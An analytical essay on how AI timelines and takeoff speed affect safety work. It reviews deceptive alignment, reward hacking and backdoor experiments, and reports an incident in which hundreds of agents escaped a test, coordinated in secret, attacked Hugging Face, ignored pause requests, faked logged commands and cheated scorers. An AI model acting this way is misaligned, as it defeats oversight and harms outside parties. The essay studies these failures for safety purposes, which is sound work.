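| Arrival and takeoff | *A* | *D* | Work done if *q* = 10 | Work done if *q* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
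| Late and slow | 30 | 5 | 140 | 190 |
| Late and fast | 30 | 0.1 | 91 | 92 |
| Early and slow | 5 | 5 | 65 | 115 |
| Early and fast | 5 | 0.1 | 16 | 17 |

If *q* is 10, a late arrival with a fast takeoff gives 90 + 1 = 91 units, and an early arrival with a slow takeoff gives 15 + 50 = 65, so both fail. If *q* is 20, the totals are 92 and 115, so only the early arrival succeeds. Doubling the later rate adds 50 units to the early case, where people have five years to use it, and 1 unit to the late case, where they have five weeks.

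A year after arrival is worth *q*/*p* years before it, which is 3.3 years when *q* is 10 and 6.7 years when *q* is 20. The early and slow future has 25 fewer years before human-level AI and 4.9 more years after it than the late and fast future. People therefore get more done in the early and slow future whenever *q*/*p* is above 25/4.9, or about 5.1.

The late and fast future falls only nine units short, though, and three more years before arrival would make up the difference. In this version of the model, a long enough timeline compensates for a takeoff of any speed.

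### Work that has to wait for real systems

Proponents of the classical argument would reject that result. They think a fast takeoff is dangerous partly because people could not learn by trial and error, and three more years without the relevant systems would not change that. To represent their view, suppose people must do at least 30 of the 100 units on human-level systems:

*q* × *D* ≥ 30

This condition does not depend on when human-level AI arrives, so a long timeline cannot make up for a fast takeoff. If a takeoff leaves five weeks, people do two units on human-level systems when *q* is 20. To meet the condition they would need a *q* of 300, a hundred times the earlier rate, however late human-level AI arrived. With a slow takeoff the condition is easy to meet, since it takes three years if *q* is 10 and eighteen months if *q* is 20. A slow takeoff can also make up for a short timeline.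 Even if human-level AI arrived today, people could do all 100 units in ten years at the lower rate or five at the higher one.

There are good reasons to think that some of the work has to wait. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, call today's safety work nearsighted because nobody knows quite what form AI will eventually take. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical model of when developers should pause for safety research, includes a related effect: what researchers learn loses value as later models replace the ones they studied. If, for simplicity, early work loses 5 per cent of its value every year, the work that still counts at arrival is

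(*p* / 0.05) × (1 − e^(−0.05 × *A*))

When *p* is 3, this comes to 13 units after 5 years and 47 after 30. It never exceeds 60, because at that level researchers lose as much each year as they gain. In this case, a long timeline cannot make up for a fast takeoff even without a separate rule about human-level systems.

But slow takeoffs do better in the model partly because it requires late work and no early work. Wei Dai gave a reason to want a long timeline as well in the comments on *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, where he wrote that the safest approaches seem to depend on hard philosophical problems, which might take a century or more to solve even if people started at once. If such problems need a certain number of years whatever the resources, *A* + *D* must be at least that long. If the minimum is 20 years, the late and fast future has enough time, with 30.1 years,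 and the early and slow one has too little, with 10, however productive those years are.

Hanson preferred to wait for concrete systems and doubted that philosophy would help much. His disagreement with Dai affects the result more than the exact values of *p* and *q* do. If Dai is right, people need a long timeline, and a slow takeoff can replace it only if it lasts for decades.

### How much people could do after arrival

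More money and more researchers would raise *q*, though probably less than proportionally, as Dai's commenters warned. One observed that various sciences had received a thousand times the resources without progressing a thousand times faster, perhaps because researchers in a much larger field struggle to find each other's best results. Another added that newcomers need more years of training as a field becomes more specialised. A student who entered the field when human-level AI arrived might still be in training when a five-year takeoff ended.

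Yudkowsky doubts that people would use the time before powerful AI arrives well. In a published exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he responds to the claim in Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds* that very powerful AI would emerge in a world that was "probably" already freaking out. He compares this with Covid, when rich countries that had mostly obtained their own vaccines did not scramble to build more factories. He also expects that an AI able to hide only 95 per cent of the meaning of its actions would bide its time. Operators, he expects, would be pleased with an early system that learned to avoid whatever they punished. Researchers could then have years of access to human-level systems and learn the wrong lesson from them.

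The delays that AI companies announced in 2026 are some evidence against his view of how people respond to danger, although most lasted only weeks. His point about concealment is harder to test because researchers cannot observe a successful deception.

### AI systems as safety researchers

AI systems could also do some of the safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this on ten known faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and obeying harmful requests disguised as something else. Two of the three researchers were at Anthropic, which makes the models that did the work.

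For each fault, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five tests for the fault, and disqualified the method if the model had become significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents could read each other's results before trying again, but could not copy behaviour from a stronger model. The researchers held back one more test to check that any improvement was real.

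The best methods narrowed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one by anywhere from 26 per cent for sycophancy to 96 per cent for exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. They narrowed it by 82 per cent for deception. The models also improved on all ten tests that the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers, with an average of two and a half years' experience, to spend up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. For every fault, the agents beat the best human method, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, compared with $150 for a researcher. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. Only the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores. Their result was also the best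 of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck.

Another of their experiments is closer to what safety researchers would need during a takeoff, which is for a weaker AI to correct a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Opus 4.8. This closed 65 per cent of the gap on an audit covering all ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full training. The two models are close in general ability, however, so this is weak evidence about whether an AI could correct a far more capable one.

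All of these experiments concern faults that a test can measure, and nobody can write a test for a fault they haven't noticed. A dangerous fault might appear only after an AI has been working for days, and each attempt to fix it would take days too. For this reason, Chen and colleagues warn that safety may improve more slowly than capability. They caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. Anthropic also found in an earlier study that automated research was practical where a program could grade the outcome, and concluded that the main difficulty was shifting to designing good tests.

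Without such tests, AI could make people overconfident. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that training pressure would leave agents making mostly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents that share the same weights and data might also make the same mistakes, so a thousand agreeing results would be much weaker evidence than a thousand independent ones. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* presents a more hopeful view, in which agents could do a huge amount of work to improve the checks. But it treats scheming, where agents only pretend to cooperate, as a separate problem.

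A short calculation relates this to the model. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the safety work in no time at all, and people do the rest at the old rate. Then

*q* = *p* / (1 − *s*)

AI would have to do 70 per cent of the work to raise *q* from 3 to 10, 85 per cent to raise it to 20, and 99 per cent to raise it to the 300 that a five-week takeoff requires. The price of $4 an hour therefore matters less than the share of the work AI can do without people checking it.

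The agents in these experiments were working before human-level AI existed, so some of their help also raises *p*. If *p* doubles to 6 and *q* is 20, the late and fast future reaches 182 units, more than the 100 it needs. It still fails the requirement for work on human-level systems, because people do only two of the 182 units after arrival.

A fast takeoff might also raise *q* by itself. If the takeoff is fast because AI does research quickly, AI may do safety research quickly too. If *q* rises in exact proportion as *D* shrinks, *q* × *D* stays the same and the speed of the takeoff no longer matters. This is a serious objection to the model, which treats *q* and *D* as separate, but it assumes that everything in safety research speeds up together. Long experiments and human checking probably would not. Forethought discusses the more general hope that people can leave their other problems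 to a superintelligence, with their own early efforts "swamped" by what it achieves. That requires a superintelligence with the right goals, so people cannot also leave it the problem of getting those goals right.

### McAleese's single rate

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower this chance by about one percentage point. At that rate, the problem would take about fifty years to solve.

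McAleese chose 50 per cent as a figure between two others. The philosopher Toby Ord had put the risk from AI this century at 10 per cent, assuming that people would make a serious effort to reduce it. With no safety work at all, McAleese thought the risk might be 90 per cent or more. For the annual rate, he considered that returns might diminish as researchers solve the easier problems, but that there would be more researchers, and their work would become more relevant as existing systems came to resemble the eventual superintelligence. He guessed that the overall decline would be roughly linear. He calls both numbers very uncertain and hopes only that they are within a factor of ten of the true values.

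McAleese counts the years until superintelligence, so a year before human-level AI reduces the risk as much as a year after it. Weighting the later years differently changes which future is safer.

| Value of a year after arrival | Risk, late and fast | Risk, early and slow |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a year before | 20% | 40% |
| 3.3 times as much | 20% | 28% |
| 6.7 times as much | 19% | 12% |

On his own assumption, the early and slow future is twice as dangerous as the late and fast one. It becomes safer only if a year after arrival is worth more than about five years before it, the same threshold as in the model. In his approach, people are never fully ready, so every year helps a little, and none of the work has to be done on human-level systems.

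To judge whether superintelligence should be delayed, McAleese also estimated the risks of waiting. He put the added risk from asteroids, nuclear war, environmental damage and similar dangers at about 0.003 per cent a year, about one three-hundredth of the risk that a year of safety research would remove. He was much more worried about engineered pandemics and other future technologies. Using Ord's estimates, he put their combined risk this century at about 8 per cent, some of which a superintelligence with the right goals might have prevented. The model leaves out these dangers of a longer timeline.

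### Trading early years for late ones

If later years are worth so much more, it could be worth reaching human-level AI sooner to get a slower takeoff. Sam Altman has called short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest combination. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* is an attempt to reconstruct his case, though its two authors did not work at OpenAI and did not fully accept the argument.

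They concede that a late arrival with a slow takeoff would be better still, but they argue that a slow takeoff becomes less likely as people wait. At the time there were only a few leading laboratories, all Western and most willing to support safety work, so they could coordinate more easily than a larger group could later. A delay would also add to any hardware overhang. Some of this has already changed, since Lifland now thinks the United States is not many years ahead of China.

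One commenter estimated that a six-month pause would take away three months later on, because computers would keep improving during it. Such a pause is worthwhile only if a later month is worth less than two earlier ones. Another commenter guessed that time during takeoff is worth ten times as much for safety research as time before it. If that is right and *p* is 3, the pause gains 1.5 units of work and loses 7.5. Both figures are guesses, but they show how a pause could reduce the total safety work done even though it gives people more time.

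A third commenter pointed out a serious weakness in the plan. Although companies can bring the arrival date forward, they can't simply choose a slow takeoff, because how fast a takeoff can be depends mostly on the technology. If the technology allows a fast one, a company that hurries gives up years before arrival and gets nothing in return.

Bostrom (2026) favours a different way of gaining later years. His working paper considers the interests of people alive today and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. For many of the parameter values he tries, the best strategy is to move quickly to human-level capability and then pause briefly before full deployment, which deliberately lengthens *D* in the model. He warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

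*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives conditions under which a later pause is better than an earlier one. Knowledge from an earlier pause protects more of the models that follow, but it has lost more of its value by the time the last ones arrive. Research may also yield more when the models are more advanced. In the paper's example, a developer spends its entire twelve-month lead on a pause and moves computing power from capability research to safety, which makes safety knowledge grow 2.16 times as fast as usual. The benefit of a pause therefore depends on what the developer does during it as well as on when it happens.

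### Does a short timeline make a slow takeoff less likely?

So far, the model has treated *A* and *D* as if any arrival date could go with any takeoff speed. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Christiano argued that a slow takeoff means AI has "a larger impact on the world, sooner", because somewhat weaker systems would already be nearly as useful as superintelligence. He did not think the comparison between chimpanzees and humans supported a fast takeoff. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, he wrote, whereas developers build AI to be useful and would not pass up such an easy improvement.

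If Christiano is right, a slow takeoff shortens the timeline but makes its last years more productive, because researchers can study powerful systems before any of them reaches human level. Suppose that early help from AI brings arrival forward from 30 years away to 15, and that people then have five years to make corrections instead of five weeks. With *q* at 10, they complete 45 + 50 = 95 units, slightly more than the 91 they would complete in the late and fast future. With *q* at 20, they complete 145. They get more done in both cases despite having about ten fewer years in total, and the calculation omits any productivity gain before arrival because it keeps *p* at 3.

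Yudkowsky called Christiano's phrasing disingenuous. He wrote that slow takeoff brings large effects sooner relative to the date when superintelligence becomes possible, but that people who believe in slow takeoff usually expect those effects *later*, counting from today. Christiano and Yudkowsky were making different comparisons. Christiano asked how a smoother path would change the arrival date if AI research were equally hard on both paths. Yudkowsky was comparing people who disagree about how hard the research is, and those who expect a slow takeoff often think more work remains. Learning that takeoff will be slow could therefore move a forecaster's arrival date earlier or later, depending on why it will be slow.

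When Dai cited Christiano's forecast that human labour might be obsolete within ten or twenty years, Hanson answered that automation had displaced jobs at a fairly steady rate for at least a century. If that trend continued, human-level AI was a long way off, and so much change so soon would need a "huge unprecedented foom-like lump of innovation". On this view, people who replace fast takeoff with a short timeline still assume a sudden jump, because their early date requires one. An early arrival would also suggest that AI progress comes in lumps, which would make a fast takeoff afterwards more likely and an early arrival followed by a slow takeoff unlikely.

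But Hanson was extrapolating from jobs, which change only after firms adopt a technology. AI could reach human level in the laboratory while employment still followed its old trend. Rapid progress in the laboratory can also come from the steady increases in spending and efficiency that Bengio and colleagues described, without a single large innovation. Even if a large innovation did bring the date of human-level AI closer, it may have come well before that date. Language models may have been such an innovation, and if so, they shortened *A* without necessarily shortening *D*.

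## What short timelines leave out, and what fills the gap

A forecast of when human-level AI will arrive leaves open how quickly superintelligence will follow. So anyone who replaces the classical premise of a fast takeoff with a premise about the arrival date has to check which of the old premise's five functions the new one can also serve.

### What a near date supplies

Short timelines work best as a reason for outsiders to act early. If safeguards take ten years and human-level AI is five years away, the work is already late, however slow the takeoff. But this reason depends partly on the other functions, because if developers could repair every fault after it appeared, starting late would be harmful but not catastrophic.

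Short timelines also explain part of the shortage of time. If human-level AI arrived soon, people would react more slowly because they would have no laws, trained inspectors or emergency procedures in place. How much this matters depends on how long the takeoff lasts. If a law takes seven years to pass, people would be without it for about a third of a twenty-year takeoff. An eight-month takeoff would end before the law passed, so only existing laws could help.

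The date when advanced AI arrives has almost no effect on how much trial and error is possible. Developers get roughly *W*/*c* attempts, where *W* is the time during which AI systems fail in ways developers can learn from but cannot yet prevent repairs, and *c* is the time one repair takes. Moving the arrival from 2060 to 2030 changes neither *W* nor *c*, unless unprepared developers make repairs more slowly. An early arrival may even help. Bengio pointed out that AI arriving within ten years will probably develop from existing systems, so faults in those systems are worth studying now.

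A near date also doesn't explain why failures would stay hidden. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2030 still has to explain why systems that lie badly and get caught would not come before one that lies well. Whether one system would outmatch all others depends on the leader's head start and on how quickly capability doubles. A six-month head start gives the same advantage in 2030 as in 2060 if the doubling time is the same.

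Deep learning researchers fill these gaps with other premises, about the advantages of digital hardware and about how developers train neural networks.

### Would human-level AI stay at human level?

Bengio's 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise* starts from two hypotheses. The first is that brains are biological machines, so a computer could in principle be as intelligent as a person. The second is that a computer with human-level *learning abilities* would generally surpass people, because it could copy itself onto any other computers it had access to and pool the experience of all the copies. It would also have the memory and bandwidth to read the whole internet fairly quickly, while a brain takes in information much more slowly.

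Bengio concludes from these hypotheses that people could build a superintelligent AI that pursues its own goals, and that it could do catastrophic harm if those goals did not strictly include human well-being. He claims only that someone *could* build such a system once people know how, not that anyone will. But he thinks someone might build one on purpose, and that companies or armies might build one by accident while competing. His argument gives no arrival date and has no step in which AI designs better AI.

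Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, bases a similar conclusion on how knowledge passes from one machine to another. Engineers could build low-power analog computers that work somewhat like brains, each relying on the quirks of its own hardware. When the hardware died, the knowledge would die with it, unless a younger machine had learned to imitate the older one's outputs. Hinton calls this kind of education "a slow and painful process". Digital computers, by contrast, can run thousands of identical copies of a model. Each copy studies different data and works out how it would change its *weights*, the strengths of its connections. All the copies then adopt the average change:

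new weights = old weights + (change 1 + change 2 + … + change *n*) / *n*

Every copy has now learned something from all *n* sets of data, although it has studied only one. Hinton said on a podcast in June 2026 that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits in this way, according to a transcript in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. His 2023 abstract attributes chatbots' ability to learn thousands of times more than any one person to this sharing. He infers that digital AI "may soon be much more intelligent than us".

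If Bengio and Hinton are right, the first AI that learned as well as a person would not merely equal people. This looks like the jump in the classical argument, but without any self-improvement. Whether it really is a jump depends on how learning ability reaches human level. As a crude model, suppose that

knowledge = pages read × amount learned per page

and that an AI system reads a thousand times as much as a person. It then knows as much as a person when it learns a thousandth as much per page, and a thousand times as much when it learns equally well. If a single breakthrough takes it from the first point to the second, it leaves people far behind overnight. If the amount it learns per page doubles every year, the same improvement takes ten years, and people spend those years with systems that know more than they do but still learn less efficiently.

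Bengio mentions that such a breakthrough could come from learning tricks that evolution has given brains but AI systems still lack. Some researchers are trying to find them. A brain runs on about 12 watts, while a cluster of 10,000 AI chips uses around a million watts. If researchers discovered an important trick, they could immediately apply it on far more powerful hardware. But the argument about copying doesn't imply that they will find the tricks all at once.

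The jump mostly disappears if "human-level" refers to how well a system performs, not how efficiently it learns. Bengio notes that developers already use pooled learning to train very large neural networks. A system that needed thousands of copies' worth of reading to become as good as a person has already used the advantage of pooled learning to reach human level. It can keep improving by reading more, but this continues the earlier trend.

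The ability to copy a model would still make a difference on the day human-level AI arrives. A human expert takes decades to raise and educate, while a company can run as many copies of a finished model as it has computers for. If it can run 100,000, to use an invented figure, it gains 100,000 skilled workers at once. But it could probably have run about as many copies of the previous, slightly worse model, so the increase is large only if the last improvement matters a great deal. That improvement might, for example, turn workers who need constant supervision into workers who need none. Copying is therefore a good reason to expect a superhuman amount of work soon after human-level AI arrives, but a weaker reason to expect any one system to become far more intelligent than a person.

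### Many copies in place of one winner

A large enough number of AI systems could be dangerous even if none of them were superintelligent. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini's philosophical survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes three ways AI might gain power. It could be far more capable than people at the relevant tasks. It could be so numerous that its copies gained power by cooperating. Or people could hand power over because AI was useful, as an army might by giving it control of drones. The last two don't require one system to outmatch all the others, and a handover requires only that people find AI useful and trust it.

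In July 2026, OpenAI's agents provided some evidence about whether copies would cooperate. OpenAI was testing them on difficult hacking tasks when they broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something.

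The agents cooperated imperfectly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. Some refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. All the agents came from two OpenAI models, and mostly from one, so the incident provides no evidence about whether systems from rival developers would cooperate.

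If AI systems would not all join together against people, people could use some of them to defend against others. Digital hardware gives AI an advantage over people because copies of a model can pool what they learn, but any developer can make such copies, so this doesn't put one developer's AI ahead of another's. Defence becomes much harder if the defending systems are copies of the attacking model, or if their training gave them the same fault.

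### How training could produce deception

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) explains how ordinary training could produce such a fault. It assumes that developers first train a network to predict large amounts of data and then adjust it with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people judge the network's behaviour and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward.

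The problem starts because people can reward only what they see. In one experiment, researchers tried to train a simulated claw to grasp a ball. The system learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, so that it appeared to the human judges to be grasping the ball. This is *reward hacking*, earning a high reward without doing what the designers wanted.

A more capable model will also have more information about its own situation, such as what its supervisors check and overlook. It can then behave well most of the time and cheat only where it predicts nobody will notice. Ngo and colleagues, like Carlsmith, warn that penalties may teach a model to avoid only the kinds of cheating that supervisors catch. They expect early cases to be crude and easy to detect.

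The argument so far doesn't assume that the model has any goal beyond its reward. The next step is that the model may learn a goal that matched the reward during training but differs from what the designers intended. In another experiment, an agent had to collect keys to open boxes. There were more boxes than keys in training, so collecting every key was a good policy. When researchers gave the agent more keys than boxes, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. Ngo and colleagues argue that capable models could learn much broader goals that apply over long periods and in unfamiliar situations.

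A model with such a goal, and enough knowledge of its situation, has a motive for Bostrom's treacherous turn. If it earns high rewards in training, people are more likely to deploy copies of it and training is less likely to change its goal. Suppose it could pursue its own goal for one day before training corrected it, or behave well for a hundred days of training and then pursue the goal for a thousand days after deployment. A model that cared only about today would misbehave and be corrected, but one that planned far enough ahead would wait. Ngo and colleagues call this behavior *deceptive alignment*. Training would then reinforce the bad goal, because that goal leads the model to behave well.

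None of these steps depends on the takeoff's speed or the arrival date. But they do not fully restore the classical claim that no visible failure would come first, because Ngo and colleagues expect crude failures early on. They claim that failures become a less reliable guide as models improve, because a model whose failures go undetected may look the same as one that no longer fails.

The last step is the least certain. When the scientists wrote, it was an open question how far existing networks planned towards goals of their own. They cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers deliberately trained models to behave well during training and badly when the date in their input indicated that they had been deployed. In the largest models, the bad behaviour often survived safety training. So deception can persist once it exists, but the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would create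 it.

### Agents that studied their test

Deceptive alignment requires a model to distinguish tests from real use. In June 2026, Hinton said that chatbots sometimes play dumb when researchers test them, or ask outright whether they are being tested (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*). He was arguing that chatbots are conscious, but a model could recognise a test without being conscious. He was also informally describing other people's research, so his remark does not establish how often this happens.

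The Hugging Face investigation provides more direct evidence. The agents identified the test they were taking, and some of them read the published paper about it. They concluded that the scoring program would check how they had found an answer as well as whether it was right. OpenAI reports that most of them had already obtained correct answers by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool the check on their methods. But OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, and their efforts did not improve their scores.

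The agents also tampered with the record of their actions. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Cotra and her fellow investigators examined, an agent pretended to run one command while running another. The examples they found were small and fairly obvious, but she could not rule out better-hidden ones. The agents were trying to fool the scoring program, not people, although people would read the same transcripts. Their behaviour therefore supports the claim by Ngo and colleagues that models will exploit what they know about how people evaluate them. It is not evidence of a long-term goal, since the agents were trying to pass the current test.

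### Did visible failures lead to correction?

Ben Garfinkel expected that under gradual progress people would notice bad goals in AI systems early and deal with them. The Hugging Face breach can be used to test this expectation, because OpenAI later published what its staff had seen and when. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports an alert in June.

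| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the message board | Staff on duty decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity made an internal service crash | The security team repaired and rebuilt the service, and the evaluations restarted |
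| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 19–21 July | A security alert led staff to the agents | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations, connected them to the breach and disclosed its part in it |

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first observation and the decision to stop. The failures were visible throughout, but the leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. The staff repaired the damage without correcting the behaviour that caused it. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the board, but the agents had a new one by 8 July.

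OpenAI also had a better way to detect the problem. It was already running programs that monitor the reasoning that models write out as they work, but not on these evaluations. When it later ran the current version of these monitors on the records, it found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. However, OpenAI ran this test itself and knew what to look for.

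The investigation suggested that OpenAI's training had encouraged the behaviour. During one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and training reinforced this. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software broke into the original, copied it and received a high reward. The test also had many tasks that may have been impossible. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

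After the breach, OpenAI changed its security and training. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or evaluates models with tools at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also rewards models for recognising an impossible task and stopping. It found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT customers can make attempts to break into computer systems more than a hundred times rarer. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but it also means the same model can behave very differently in another setting.

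A second incident tested some of these changes in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time monitors detected it, and OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). By November, the company had a system that automatically pauses this work if a research model reaches the internet. OpenAI had become much better at detecting and stopping this kind of behaviour, but its models still attempted it.

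In a pilot review, outside investigators from METR and the research organisation Redwood Research found further weaknesses, including a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them in October that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

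Garfinkel was therefore partly right. People corrected something after a failure too large to ignore, but smaller failures of the same kind had not prompted a correction. If today's agents are similar enough to later systems for their failures to be informative, the case also counts against the strongest classical claim, that the first informative failure would be irreversible.

One case cannot show how often people would notice such failures in time. It is also a biased sample, because a group of agents that left no trace would not appear in anyone's records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the breach was one of 80 incidents. If the allegation is true, the breach was not isolated, but we still wouldn't know from the number alone how many incidents staff caught early.

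The evidence about causes is also limited. Cotra and two colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). METR says a thorough inquiry would need far more access, including the ability to run the models, read complete transcripts and interview staff. METR would also like experiments that remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Without such work, outsiders cannot tell whether the new training removes the tendency to cheat or teaches models to cheat less visibly.

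Cotra fears there may not be another warning this clear. Six months earlier, she writes, a typical publicly known case involved a single agent that altered a test or opened a file of answers. She expects that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. This is her personal forecast, and agents capable of this would not necessarily try it.

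If she is right, though, the period in which failures are both serious and easy to see lasts about a year. OpenAI made its first observation in late May and resumed training under tighter controls on 1 October, about four months later. With a *W* of twelve months and a *c* of four, developers get three attempts. If the period lasted ten years, they would get thirty, whether it began in 2026 or in 2060.

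## Do people who accept short timelines accept the danger?

A short timeline supports only part of what a fast takeoff supports in the classical argument, so someone could expect human-level AI within a few years and still see no great danger in it. If many people hold that view, a short timeline isn't sufficient for alarm, and it isn't necessary either if people who expect human-level AI to arrive late are also alarmed.

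Forecasts have shortened enough since 2022 to provide a rough test of whether people who accept short timelines also accept the danger. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* draws on an essay by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner to show how the labels have changed. Before ChatGPT, a short timeline meant something like 10 to 20 years, and people who held one wanted to start preparing at once. People with long timelines saw no sign of human-level AI within 30 years and thought preparation premature. The paper's present-day example of a long timeline is from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. That was 20 years away when he gave it, so it would once have counted as short. If alarmed and calm people had disagreed mainly about the date, much of the argument should be over by now.

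### Early arrival, little change

In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who aren't worried about extinction expect human-level AI very soon but a very long wait before AI transforms the world. She suggests that this is why the argument continues.

To compare the views, she supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then asks how many years of progress at the old human pace those fields would make in each calendar year.

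On the fast view, AI systems spend months improving AI until it is vastly superhuman. Physical technology hardly changes in that time, then makes centuries of progress within months, weeks or even days. On what Cotra calls the slow view, the feedback loop also needs machines to automate the physical production behind AI. People see signs of this beforehand, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra thinks the unworried people expect automation to make research modestly faster, or merely to stop it from slowing down, which in her terms is no takeoff at all.

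A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Let *m* be the number of old-style years of progress per calendar year. Then

lead in technology = *m* × lead in calendar time

If *m* is 1.2, a country that is six months ahead in AI gains a lead of about seven months in technology. If *m* is 400, the lead is two hundred years, and the country could probably impose its will on everyone else. Both values are invented, and in both cases AI automates science in 2028. Cotra also cites the view, from the economics blog Marginal Revolution, that AI might add half a percentage point to annual growth. An economy growing at 2.5 per cent a year instead of 2 would be about 10 per cent larger after twenty years, which is welcome but not frightening.

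Cotra presents this as a suspicion, without a survey, and she points out a complication. People who expect "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) within a year or two are especially likely to mean something mild by it, which makes the takeoff they expect look longer than it is. According to Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said in March 2026 that AGI had effectively already been achieved. Someone who defines AGI that mildly has a timeline of zero but may still think that AI able to do nearly all intellectual work is far off. Some people with short timelines are therefore calm partly because they are forecasting less capable AI.

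Cotra also measures takeoff by its effect on technology, so a takeoff she calls slow can be fast by Bostrom's measure. Someone might expect superintelligence in 2029 but little change in batteries or spacecraft before 2040. They could be calm about the danger only if they believed that a superintelligence could do little harm with the technology of 2029.

### Altman's safest combination

Sam Altman (2023) went further and counted a short timeline as an advantage. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI considered short timelines with a slow takeoff "the safest quadrant" in a grid of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoffs. He hoped this combination would make coordination easier, reduce the hardware overhang, and allow time to solve the safety problem by experiment.

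Altman took the danger seriously. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI promises to operate as if the risks were existential, and expects the transition to go "pretty quickly in the final stages" even if it starts slowly. OpenAI planned to release weaker systems first so that the world would face fewer situations with only "one shot to get it right". Altman's preference therefore depends on trial and error, which a fast takeoff would rule out according to the classical argument. He wanted AGI early largely because he thought that would make a slow takeoff more likely.

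The two outside writers who reconstructed his case noted that it also depends on the safety problem being fairly tractable. Developers would have to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, and the writers said they lacked the technical expertise to judge whether this would work. If it doesn't, the safest of the four combinations could still be very dangerous.

Readers of *Planning for AGI and beyond* on the forum LessWrong also disputed the link between an early date and a small overhang. One objected that if human-level AI comes very soon, developers will not yet have used all the computing power they could, so the overhang would be large. Another explained that researchers who stop for ten years while chips keep improving return to a large stock of unused computing power, whereas researchers who keep working use the better chips as they appear. Altman's argument is therefore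 stronger against a pause in research than against a long timeline. Other readers thought that the release of ChatGPT had intensified the race between companies, which makes coordination harder, and that Altman's efforts to raise money for chip factories would increase the computing power he was worried about.

Altman's forecast has since moved out of the quadrant he preferred. In February 2026 he said AGI was "pretty close" and that there would be "a faster takeoff than I originally thought", which he found stressful, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*. CIOL's *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that in the same month he defended the gradual release of AI systems as "working surprisingly well so far".

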